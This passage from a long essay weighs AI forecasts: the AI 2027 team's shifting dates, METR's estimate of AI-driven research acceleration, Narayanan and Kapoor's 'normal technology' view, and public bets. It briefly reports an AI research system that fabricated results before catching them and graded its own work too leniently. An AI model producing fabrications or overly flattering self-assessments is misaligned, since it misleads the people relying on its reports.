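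The forecast's biggest error in the August grading was about public salience, or how much ordinary people think about AI. The survey the forecasters had chosen as a measure showed no progress. They wondered whether they should have picked a better one, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. They may be right, but people rarely question a measure when the result favors them. They were more straightforward about China. AI 2027 has the Chinese government combining its AI projects by mid-2026, and they wrote that this had apparently not happened.

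Outsiders have done some of the checking. In 2025 one critic went through the team's timelines model, and one of the model's authors accepted some of the criticisms and agreed to change the write-up. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, written by a sceptic, predicts that by the end of that year AI will not outperform most AI researchers or programmers, and that it will not substantially speed up software projects. Someone who was apparently a member of the *AI 2027* team replied that they all expected their milestones to come after 2027 too. By then, a lack of dramatic progress in 2027 would have been little help in deciding which side was right.

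### Dates that moved both ways

The team has changed its forecasts several times, and has also changed what it forecasts:

- A **superhuman coder** is the milestone in the original timelines forecast.
- An **Automated Coder** is slightly weaker. It is good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A **Superhuman AI Researcher** is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
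- A **Top-Expert-Dominating AI** is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which makes it close to strong AGI.

The table gives median forecasts, except in the last row.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
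| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

Only the three middle rows are directly comparable. The last step is bigger than it looks, because replacing researchers requires more of a system than replacing programmers. In August Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029, and he was the most bullish member of the team.

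*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the April change. New models had kept to a fast trend, so Kokotajlo now thought that time horizons were doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. He also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At one doubling every four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months. It is harder for others to check than the new doubling time, because it rests on his judgement rather than on measurements.

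In August the team added a method based on how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo's best guess was that AI made programmers twice as fast, and that the speed-up minus 1 was doubling every five months. He thought an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. The speed-up minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the simple version of this method gives May 2028 for the Automated Coder. If the doubling time is three and a half months instead, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggested after a correction, the date is November 2027.

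Kokotajlo was struck that methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates. But the same few people chose the inputs for each, and they acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing beliefs. They tried to choose the inputs before looking at the results, though Lifland had seen some results before he chose his uplift figures.

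Medians also make these forecasts sound more precise than they are. Lifland's August forecast gave an 80% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between June 2027 and October 2070. With a range that wide, he could move his median by two years without contradicting himself.

The August update also made all the team's forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. The team's documents had implied that its forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, but some members had been assuming that they did not. The condition is fair because the team stated it before the forecast dates arrived, but it can explain only delays that somebody deliberately caused. If a company stops training for three months, for example, that explains a delay of about three months.

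### METR's estimate

The November revision came five days after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had examined Anthropic's research for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and looked at internal data on models, computing power and staffing.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers.

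Readers can't check most of the case. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

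The redactions matter most for the claim that AI caused the acceleration. Without that claim, a fast year at Anthropic would not support the core claim of *AI 2027*. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this guess. Cotra works at METR, but she did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report.

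She calculates how much AI would have to speed up researchers' work to double overall progress. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power for training, so AI would have to make algorithms improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so working faster doesn't speed up their discoveries by the same amount. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, so she puts the figure at around ten. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

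Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, finds such figures implausible. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, the median answer was to give up 40% of their colleagues rather than go back to an older model. By his calculation, that implies they work only about 1.3 times as fast.

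Tadepalli suspects that faster growth in computing power for experiments explains much of the acceleration. METR had ruled out this explanation for training computing power, but not for experimental computing power. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computers. In a model he borrows from another researcher, doubling experimental computing power relative to its trend makes progress 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI. If total progress has doubled in speed, that would still leave a factor of about 1.6 unexplained.

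The shape of the data is ambiguous too. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a forum user redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. A new kind of model can speed up progress for a while without AI doing any of the research.

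None of these objections shows that METR is wrong, and its staff saw evidence that its critics didn't. But for now, anyone outside Anthropic and METR who accepts the 80% figure is relying mostly on METR's judgement.

### A success for the core, a failure for the model

Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI and calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In February, the speed-up had been among the scenario's worst results, but nine months later it was one of the few measures on which events had overtaken the forecast.

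In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the team's own model put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged this openly and looked into possible causes, including bad inputs and missing features, but reached no firm conclusion. On this measure, the model did worse than the story the team wrote in April 2025, despite a year of work to improve it.

So "off on timing" is a poor description of what happened in November. It fits 2025 better, when the dates slipped. Even then the team wasn't being evasive, because they published new dates each time. The dates also moved in both directions, later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, as one would expect if the team was following the evidence.

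The November 2026 speedup looks more like a core prediction starting to come true while an auxiliary model failed. That failure still matters because the team used the same model for some of its new dates. They kept only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, and in those the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. But the model had given such futures a very low probability. If it was wrong about why progress would accelerate, the few runs that happened to match may predict later progress poorly. Simpler extrapolations, which rely less on the model, gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

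METR's evidence bears mainly on the first part of the core claim, that AI will soon automate AI research, and less on the second, that an intelligence explosion will follow. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says the report made him much more confident of the first but only moderately more confident of the second. An explosion requires each improvement in AI to produce enough extra research to make the next improvement come faster. The report counts against the view that a shortage of computing power would stop this almost immediately, but he thinks the shortage could still limit the explosion later. Tadepalli adds that people who expect a long wait usually doubt the next step, from AI that is superhuman at AI research to AI that is superhuman at everything, which METR did not study.

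In a rough calculation, the doubts about METR's estimate more than halve the evidence it provides for the core claim. Suppose a real AI-driven speed-up of this size by now had a 20% chance if the core claim is true and a 4% chance if it is false. Observing one for certain would favour the claim by 5 to 1, or about 2.3 bits. If there is also a 10% chance that METR would have reported such a speed-up when there wasn't one, the report has a 28% chance if the claim is true and about a 14% chance if it is false. The report then favours the claim by only about 2 to 1, or one bit.

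One bit of evidence is still useful because the prediction was risky. Earlier in 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. If Anthropic published more of the evidence, the estimate could rise towards 2.3 bits or fall to zero.

### What would count against the core by the end of 2028

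The team now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, so its forecast now conflicts with that of the sceptic who expects AI to remain worse than most researchers through that year. Others hold views in between. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat less than an even chance. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a deliberate slowdown.

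If none exists by then and nobody has slowed development down, the November forecast will have failed badly. For example, if the team would give an 80% chance of one by that date and a sceptic would give 20%, its absence favours the sceptic by 4 to 1. But the failure would mainly be one of dates. The core claim is about what happens after AI takes over the research, and the team could say that AI hasn't done so yet. By Dorling's rule, that excuse would count against them more than it would have in 2025, because they have become surer of the date.

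Two other outcomes would damage the core claim. In one, a company hands nearly all its AI research to AI and keeps adding computing power at the usual rate, but a year later its models are improving no faster than Anthropic's were in late 2026. In February, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the time from full coding automation to superintelligence was about one year and Lifland's was about two, so they would find a year without faster progress very hard to explain.

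The other outcome could appear even if people still do some of the research. AI might keep making researchers faster while overall progress falls back towards its rate before October 2025. That would suggest experiments, data or something else had become the bottleneck, as Davidson thinks possible. METR or another outside group would need to repeat the measurement with the same index and starting period, and companies would have to let it publish enough evidence for others to check the result.

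## Whether "AI as normal technology" and forecasts of slow progress can fail

*AI 2027* gave readers many dates to check, while people who expect slow change have given fewer. In their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they were describing the median outcome and had not tried to quantify probabilities, though they had tried to make predictions that would show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. Some of those predictions are risky, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their central claim is not.

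### A deliberately weak claim

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) summarized their view as the claim that a long chain of causes lies between a more capable AI and any effect on society. On this view, benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it. Many of the limits on how fast AI affects society lie outside the AI, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

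Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who accepts this account of causes already holds their view, whatever effects that person expects AI to have. Many readers find the view almost tautological, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call it "a very weak claim".

A weak claim is more likely to be true, but confirming it gives less support to the view behind it. For example, Kokotajlo's group can accept that bureaucracies are slow today and still expect a superintelligence to persuade them to cut red tape. *AI is Not Normal Technology* criticises inferring "AI is normal technology" from "impacts arrive gradually". The impacts of a very abnormal technology could also look gradual in its early years.

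Narayanan has a good example of a limit that lies outside the AI itself. In slides for a World Bank conference, he quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect radiology to grow for decades. Narayanan notes that nobody seems to have identified a skill at which radiologists still beat AI, so perhaps a job is more than a bundle of tasks. Hinton's forecast failed, and the reason fits the normal-technology view. But Narayanan and Kapoor already knew about radiology when they wrote their essay, so the example illustrates their view but isn't a prediction that came true.

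Interest in "AI as Normal Technology" surged in 2025 when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the essay, told the new converts that they had misunderstood it. They wrote that their view doesn't depend on how fast AI improves, so a poor model doesn't support it and a breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of it.

The second half of that is too strong. They accept in a footnote to the guide that recursive self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong, so any breakthrough that brings it closer must already count slightly against them. Suppose someone would be 30% confident in the view if self-improvement arrived within a decade and 80% confident if it didn't. If they give self-improvement a 20% chance of arriving in that time, their confidence today should be 70%. A new model that raises that chance to 40% should lower their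 confidence to 60%, even before the model has affected anybody's job.

Part of the view can't be refuted by any forecast because it is advice. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the view as a prescription as well as a prediction, because they think people can choose how to use AI. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, complains that it tried to get a timeline from them and couldn't. They had compared themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution who couldn't have foreseen electricity, so the group guessed that they meant a delay of 50 to 100 years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that detailed scenarios for 2035 or 2045 make sense only within the other side's worldview. That is a reasonable excuse for not writing a scenario, but a forecaster can give a probability without one.

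### The claims that could fail

Narayanan and Kapoor have made several more specific claims in their essays and in the joint essay with the *AI 2027* authors.

| Claim | When people can check it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative economic effects take decades | Gradually, through the 2030s | A few years of growth or job losses far outside the historical range |
| Nobody develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade | By late 2035 | One system that learns new jobs as well as top humans do |
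| For at least 50 years, people outperform the best AI at many jobs | It could fail any year but can't succeed before 2075 | AI that does nearly every job better than people |
| Recursive self-improvement does not lead to superintelligence | After AI takes over AI research | AI takes over the research and soon far surpasses people |
| AI does not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests | Now | A clear and repeated lead over trained teams |

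Proponents of "AI as normal technology" think nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory by making language models bigger, because it would have to learn from the real world, which limits how fast it can be developed. This claim matters most, because they conceded in the joint Asterisk essay that their view would be wrong if the claim proved false. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* treats it as a key assumption behind slow timelines and examines what follows if AGI "can't be developed in an ivory tower".

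A losing forecaster could still dispute the result. Narayanan and Kapoor think that whether a system is AGI depends on its surroundings as well as the system itself, and they have argued that people might not know AGI had been built even after it happened. The joint essay's "humans in the cloud" definition helps because judges could apply it by giving one system ten unfamiliar jobs and comparing it with skilled newcomers. Unless both camps agree on a test like that beforehand, it may be hard to get the loser to concede.

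The 50-year claim could be proven false before the 50 years are up, but "many jobs" is vague. If AI outperforms people at 95% of occupations in 2040, the remaining 5% could still be dozens of jobs, and Narayanan and Kapoor could say they were right. Specifying how many jobs count as "many" would fix this.

Forecasting gives the quickest test. Narayanan and Kapoor think that chance events limit forecasting accuracy and that well-trained teams are already close to that limit. The AI Futures Project argues that nobody has reason to put the limit at the human level, because that level keeps rising. Someone looking for the ceiling in 1980 would have picked professional pundits, and in 2010 they would have picked individual superforecasters.

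AI forecasters have since caught up with human ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* compares two AI forecasters with a human superforecaster on a question that can't be settled until 2040. The AIs gave 7% and 8.8%, and she gave 5–10% depending on the wording. This agreement doesn't show that any of them is right, so scored contests are better evidence. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson of the forecasting site Metaculus reports that ten professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the professionals' lead was 20 points.

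Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows a tie, but it would be a coincidence for the trend to stop exactly at the human level unless they are right about the ceiling. If the bots are clearly ahead by the end of 2027, the prediction will have failed for the kinds of question in the contest. They could still avoid that conclusion, because they count people's mastery of tools, including AI, as part of human ability. A human team allowed to use the best AI forecaster could always copy its answers and tie. Narayanan and Kapoor should hold themselves to their original wording, which allowed only "simple automated tools".

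### A workshop that found nothing to argue about

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, hosted the July 2025 workshop where the two camps failed to find a strong near-term disagreement. Kapoor attended, as did Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and Nicholas Carlini. Carlini then wrote the first draft of the joint essay, and the others revised it until it represented their views.

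In their joint essay of November 2025, both sides agreed that strong AGI would "probably" not arrive before 2029, but one side only just agreed. Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035, and they thought arrival in 2027 was plausible but faster than they expected. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't expect strong AGI any time soon. "Probably" may therefore have covered anything from slightly better than even odds to near certainty.

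They also forecast that the world in early 2029 would probably still look basically as it did in 2025. People would still do most jobs, and AI would not be able to discover new science independently.

The last part already looks wrong, at least for mathematics. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the computer-checked proof ran to 17.4 million lines, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the proof and a report about AI speeding up AI research spooked many people in the industry.

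Claude had a human partner, so someone could object that it did not work independently. That objection is weaker against results OpenAI published the month before. Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported that the company had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of an error. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. People chose the problems, but a doctoral student can make a discovery while working on a problem a supervisor suggested.

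A stricter objection is that mathematics is not science, because mathematicians don't have to run experiments. The joint essay doesn't define "science", so its authors could make this objection, but they would have to explain why they didn't make an exception for mathematics in 2025, when AI had already won gold at the Olympiad. The fairest verdict is that the forecast failed for mathematics more than two years early and remains open for sciences that depend on experiments.

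This failure is almost no evidence of which camp is right, because both signed the same statement. Only someone outside both camps who had expected such discoveries would gain credibility from it.

*AI 2027* might reply that it had been less sure than Narayanan and Kapoor. If it had recorded a probability of 40% and they had recorded 10%, the proofs would favour it by 4 to 1, or two bits. Its view may well have been something like that. But nobody recorded separate numbers, and Tetlock's experts remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had. A statement that everybody can sign is useful for finding common policies, but it leaves out the differences needed to test the rival views.

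A reader of the joint essay asked each side what evidence from the next two or three years would most change its mind. The authors had said they were still working together on ways to tell which of the two futures was coming before either arrived.

### Is the gap between benchmarks and usefulness an excuse?

In the joint essay, both sides expected AI to match human experts on most existing benchmarks soon, possibly by 2027 or 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor added that this wouldn't make the underlying jobs easy to automate. For example, an AI could fix every bug in SWE-bench better than a person and still be unable to replace a software engineer. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agreed that there was a gap between doing well on benchmarks and doing the job, but thought it was smaller.

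Before the scores went up, Narayanan and Kapoor said that benchmarks don't measure real usefulness, so the claim doesn't look like an ad hoc repair. But people can prepare an excuse in advance, and this claim could be used to explain away any high score. It is fair only if the people who make it say how to measure usefulness directly and accept the result.

Kapoor has begun to do this. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a Nature Portfolio news article, describes his team's "shadow evaluation". The team took the research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to a system built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of computing for each. One task was to find a way to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was to design a fault detector for a type of neural network. The original authors, who knew the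 problems better than a tired reviewer would, then graded the AI's papers.

They gave them 2 and 1 out of 6. The system handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments in a few days without getting stuck, and it caught its own fabrications. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, didn't go back when a method failed, and reviewed its own work too leniently. It kept narrowing its conclusions until they meant very little. It also left much of its time and money unused.

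This was a risky test, because good grades would have counted against Kapoor's view. But two papers are a small sample, and researchers grading a rival attempt at their own problem may favor their own approach. Another expert thought tighter controls on the system would have fixed some of the failures. Kapoor's team is still improving the system, so a better score next year might come from a better model or from better tools around the same model.

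Other groups have found similar limits. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which models tried to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they hadn't seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars of computing. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents finish 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, but fail about 75% of complex coding tasks in one area. OpenAI has no obvious reason to understate its agents' abilities to investors, so its admission that people are still central to the work is more believable.

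These results support the claim of a gap. They don't show that the gap prevents AI from speeding up research, and METR found that AI was already doing so at Anthropic. An assistant that can't choose a good research question can still save a lot of time for someone who can. In 2025, both camps predicted that partial automation would speed up research, though "not dramatically so". They didn't say whether doubling the pace would count as dramatic.

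In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues went further and described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The mathematical proofs fit the first half of this claim, because a computer can check them. The claim is also consistent with the joint essay's prediction that AI would be useful in practice where people could verify its work. But a single measurement of open-ended research can't show that the gap is growing. Kapoor's team plans to repeat its evaluations regularly, and it would help to set a pass mark first, because otherwise whatever AI learns to do next could be reclassified as checkable. They might agree, for example, that an average grade of 4 out of 6 on ten new papers would show that AI can do open-ended AI research.

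### What changed in November 2026

Kapoor and colleagues published their new statement when they announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). The last of their four theses is that society needs many defences against AI's risks besides alignment, above all more resilience.

The theses about AI's transformative effects and the slow pace of organisational change are not new. The 2025 essay already called technologies such as electricity transformative, and its authors complained in the guide that people mistook them for AI sceptics. Readers who thought they had conceded to the other side were mostly noticing a change of emphasis.

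What they say about recursive self-improvement has changed more.

| Date | What they said about recursive self-improvement |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | The AI community is nowhere close to it. The core view would hold even if it happened, though it would make them more likely to be wrong |
| July 2026 | The framework is correct "unless and until" a discontinuity such as self-improvement |
| November 2026 | They take the possibility seriously and will test for it regularly |

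The July version comes from a conference talk that Narayanan (2026) published with his slides as *What will be left for us to work on?* He also said that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, and that he wasn't worried about self-improvement. So he still held that limits outside the AI matter most. But a view that holds "even in the face of" self-improvement is bolder than one that holds until self-improvement arrives. The condition had moved from a footnote in the guide to the first of the talk's three arguments.

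The change is legitimate, since they made it before anyone had settled whether AI can improve itself without people. But it also makes the view harder to refute. If self-improvement arrives and transforms the economy in three years, the 2025 version would be badly wrong, while someone holding the July version could say that its condition no longer applied. The two versions therefore need separate track records.

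It's harder to tell whether Narayanan and Kapoor have become less confident. "Nowhere close" was an auxiliary assumption, and regular testing suggests they are now less sure of it. By Dorling's arithmetic, giving up an assumption they were sure of should make the core of their view somewhat less credible, but they never assigned a probability to either, and none of the four theses contains a date.

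### Jobs and working hours

Narayanan and Kapoor say they would accept evidence about adoption that shows how many people use AI, for how long and for what, but not evidence that shows only how many have access to it. In 2025 they pointed out that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. About 12% of American doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

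Their original essay used an August 2024 survey in the same way. In the survey, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, compared with 20% who had used a personal computer three years after its mass-market launch. But AI accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. After accounting for hours of use and the price of a computer, they saw no clear sign that AI was spreading faster than past technologies.

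Kokotajlo's group rejects that measure. They say people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, but it changed shopping. They cite studies in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. They also think AI laboratories, governments and armies matter far more than the average user. The two sides therefore look at different people and different numbers, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that each side becomes surer of its own reading as more evidence comes in.

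The job figures for late 2026 look much like what the normal-technology view would predict. US unemployment was 4.0% in November, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies blamed on AI. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off more than 1.5 million people a month.

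Young people may be worse off. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so AI may not be the main cause in Canada.

Spending on AI has grown much faster than jobs have disappeared. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). Kokotajlo's group thinks willingness to pay is the simplest measure of how much AI matters to its users. But a company can buy a lot of AI before it reorganises any work, and Narayanan and Kapoor would want to know how many hours the money represents. In *GenAI as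 Normal Technology Adoption*, Lee Vinsel (2026) told a meeting of historians that people were adopting AI in "the most normal way imaginable", but this is a scholar's opinion and adds no figures.

Low unemployment is only weak evidence for the normal-technology view, because Kokotajlo's group, which wrote *AI 2027*, also expected AI to behave normally until strong AGI arrives. In the joint essay, they agreed that workers who lost tasks to earlier AI would probably be able to switch to others. The camps disagree about what happens after strong AGI arrives. Suppose AI can replace a company's research staff in 2027, as Kokotajlo's group expects. If Narayanan and Kapoor gave unemployment below 6% at the end of 2030 a 70% chance in that case, and Kokotajlo's group gave it 10%, that outcome would favour the normal-technology view by 7 to 1, or about 2.8 bits. Mass unemployment in 2029 would favour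 Kokotajlo's group. Neither camp has published such numbers, and they would need to do so before 2027 is over.

### Barnett and Besiroglu's bet

Other forecasters have bet on slow progress in AI itself, which Narayanan and Kapoor's view does not require. In 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who later helped to write the attack on Yudkowsky and Soares, offered an even-money bet to people who expected powerful AI soon. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gives the terms. They would win if no more than one of these things happened before 1 January 2026:

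- AI scores above 80% on every task in MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.
- A laboratory trains one model with more than 10³⁰ operations, or on hardware worth $1 billion.
- AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
- AI solves at least 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt.
- AI wins gold in a version of the International Mathematical Olympiad for machines.
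- A robot washes dishes and puts them away reliably, at close to human speed.
- Tesla's self-driving system makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

This bet was well made in that it had a deadline, outsiders could check most of the events, and both men had something to lose. But winning required that at least six of the seven events not happen, which is harder than it looks. If the events were independent and equally likely, the bet was worth taking at even money only if each had less than about a 23% chance of happening.

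Early on, Barnett wrote on the prediction site Manifold that he and Besiroglu would very probably lose the bet unless something odd happened, such as people no longer publishing results on those benchmarks. He said that his timelines had been too long and that he hadn't thought carefully about the milestones. Past trends implied that AI would reach enough milestones for them to lose unless progress slowed a lot. In March 2023, nearly three years before the deadline, he conceded his side of the bet and arranged to pay, without asking Besiroglu to do the same.

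By the end of 2025, AI had scored above 90% on the MATH benchmark and reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The second result could be disputed on a technicality, because the machine version of the contest had its own rules on formal proofs, but Barnett had already said he had no interest in winning that way.

Few of Tetlock's experts responded like this. Barnett didn't say that he was almost right or that the timing was slightly off. But his second reason limits what the loss shows. If ordinary trends already led to those milestones, many people with long timelines should have expected them too, so reaching them is only modest evidence that AI will soon transform the world. The loss shows more clearly that he had misjudged the trends, which he acknowledged.

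### Gary Marcus's lists

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. If the title meant that neural networks would soon stop improving, it was badly wrong. Marcus has said he meant only that bigger networks would not become reliable or reason well unless developers combined them with symbolic methods, which follow explicit rules as ordinary computer programs do.

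His lists of tasks are easier to score. In May 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would be able to do fewer than three of five tasks by 2029. The tasks were following a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk didn't take the bet.

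In December 2024 Marcus made a similar bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI can do eight of the ten tasks on their list by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

The odds are better evidence of Brundage's views than of Marcus's. At ten to one, Brundage should accept the bet only if he thinks AI has at least a 91% chance of success, while Marcus can accept if he thinks the chance is any lower. Three of the tasks are also extremely demanding: a Pulitzer-worthy book, an Oscar-worthy screenplay and a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery, each with little or no human help. AI has to complete at least one of these, because the other seven tasks aren't enough to win. A win for Marcus would show that Brundage was overconfident, but it would be only weak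 evidence that AI has hit a wall.

The bet remains open. Recent work with computer-checked proofs has brought AI much closer to completing the task about proofs, but the task requires AI to handle "arbitrary" ones. The judges may also have to decide whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts as a discovery worthy of a Nobel, and how much Alpöge's part in it matters.

Marcus also publishes predictions each year. For 2025, he correctly predicted that AGI would not arrive, but this carried little risk because most of the people he argues with expected the same. He took a bigger risk in predicting that no single system would manage more than four of the ten tasks by the end of that year.

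When models improve, Marcus often credits the symbolic tools around them. In July 2025 he argued that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated his approach, because they did better when they could run computer code. He had recommended combining networks with such tools for years, so he didn't invent this explanation to fit the new results. His explanation implies that a network without those tools should do much worse at hard reasoning. Later that month, an OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by writing its proofs in ordinary language, without tools. That result counts against his view, which would be easier to test if he said which of next year's results a network could not achieve alone.

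### A disagreement with a date

Forecasts of slow progress are much faster than they used to be. Ege Erdil, who runs Mechanize with Barnett and Besiroglu, gives 2040 as his median for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on more than he had expected when they met on his podcast in November 2026. Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that ends in AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

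Those two numbers make a better test than anything the camps found in their two-day workshop. If the explosion happens, the odds shift in Kokotajlo's favour by at least 2.5 to 1, or 1.3 bits. If 2029 arrives without one, they shift in Erdil's favour by at least 1.6 to 1, or about 0.7 bits. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam, the largest online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence by then.

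## What forecasting tournaments reveal about the disagreement

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about something that can be checked within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers work with Tetlock, has looked for similar disagreements in larger groups. The researchers wanted to know whether people with opposite views about AI and extinction could persuade each other and, if not, which near-term events would change their minds.

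In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in short-range forecasting tournaments) estimated the risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The organisers rewarded them for sharing persuasive arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%.

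Scott Alexander suggested that many participants were new to the arguments about AI and extinction, and had to absorb them while working on a dozen other questions. The Institute's next project dealt only with AI.

### Eight weeks of argument

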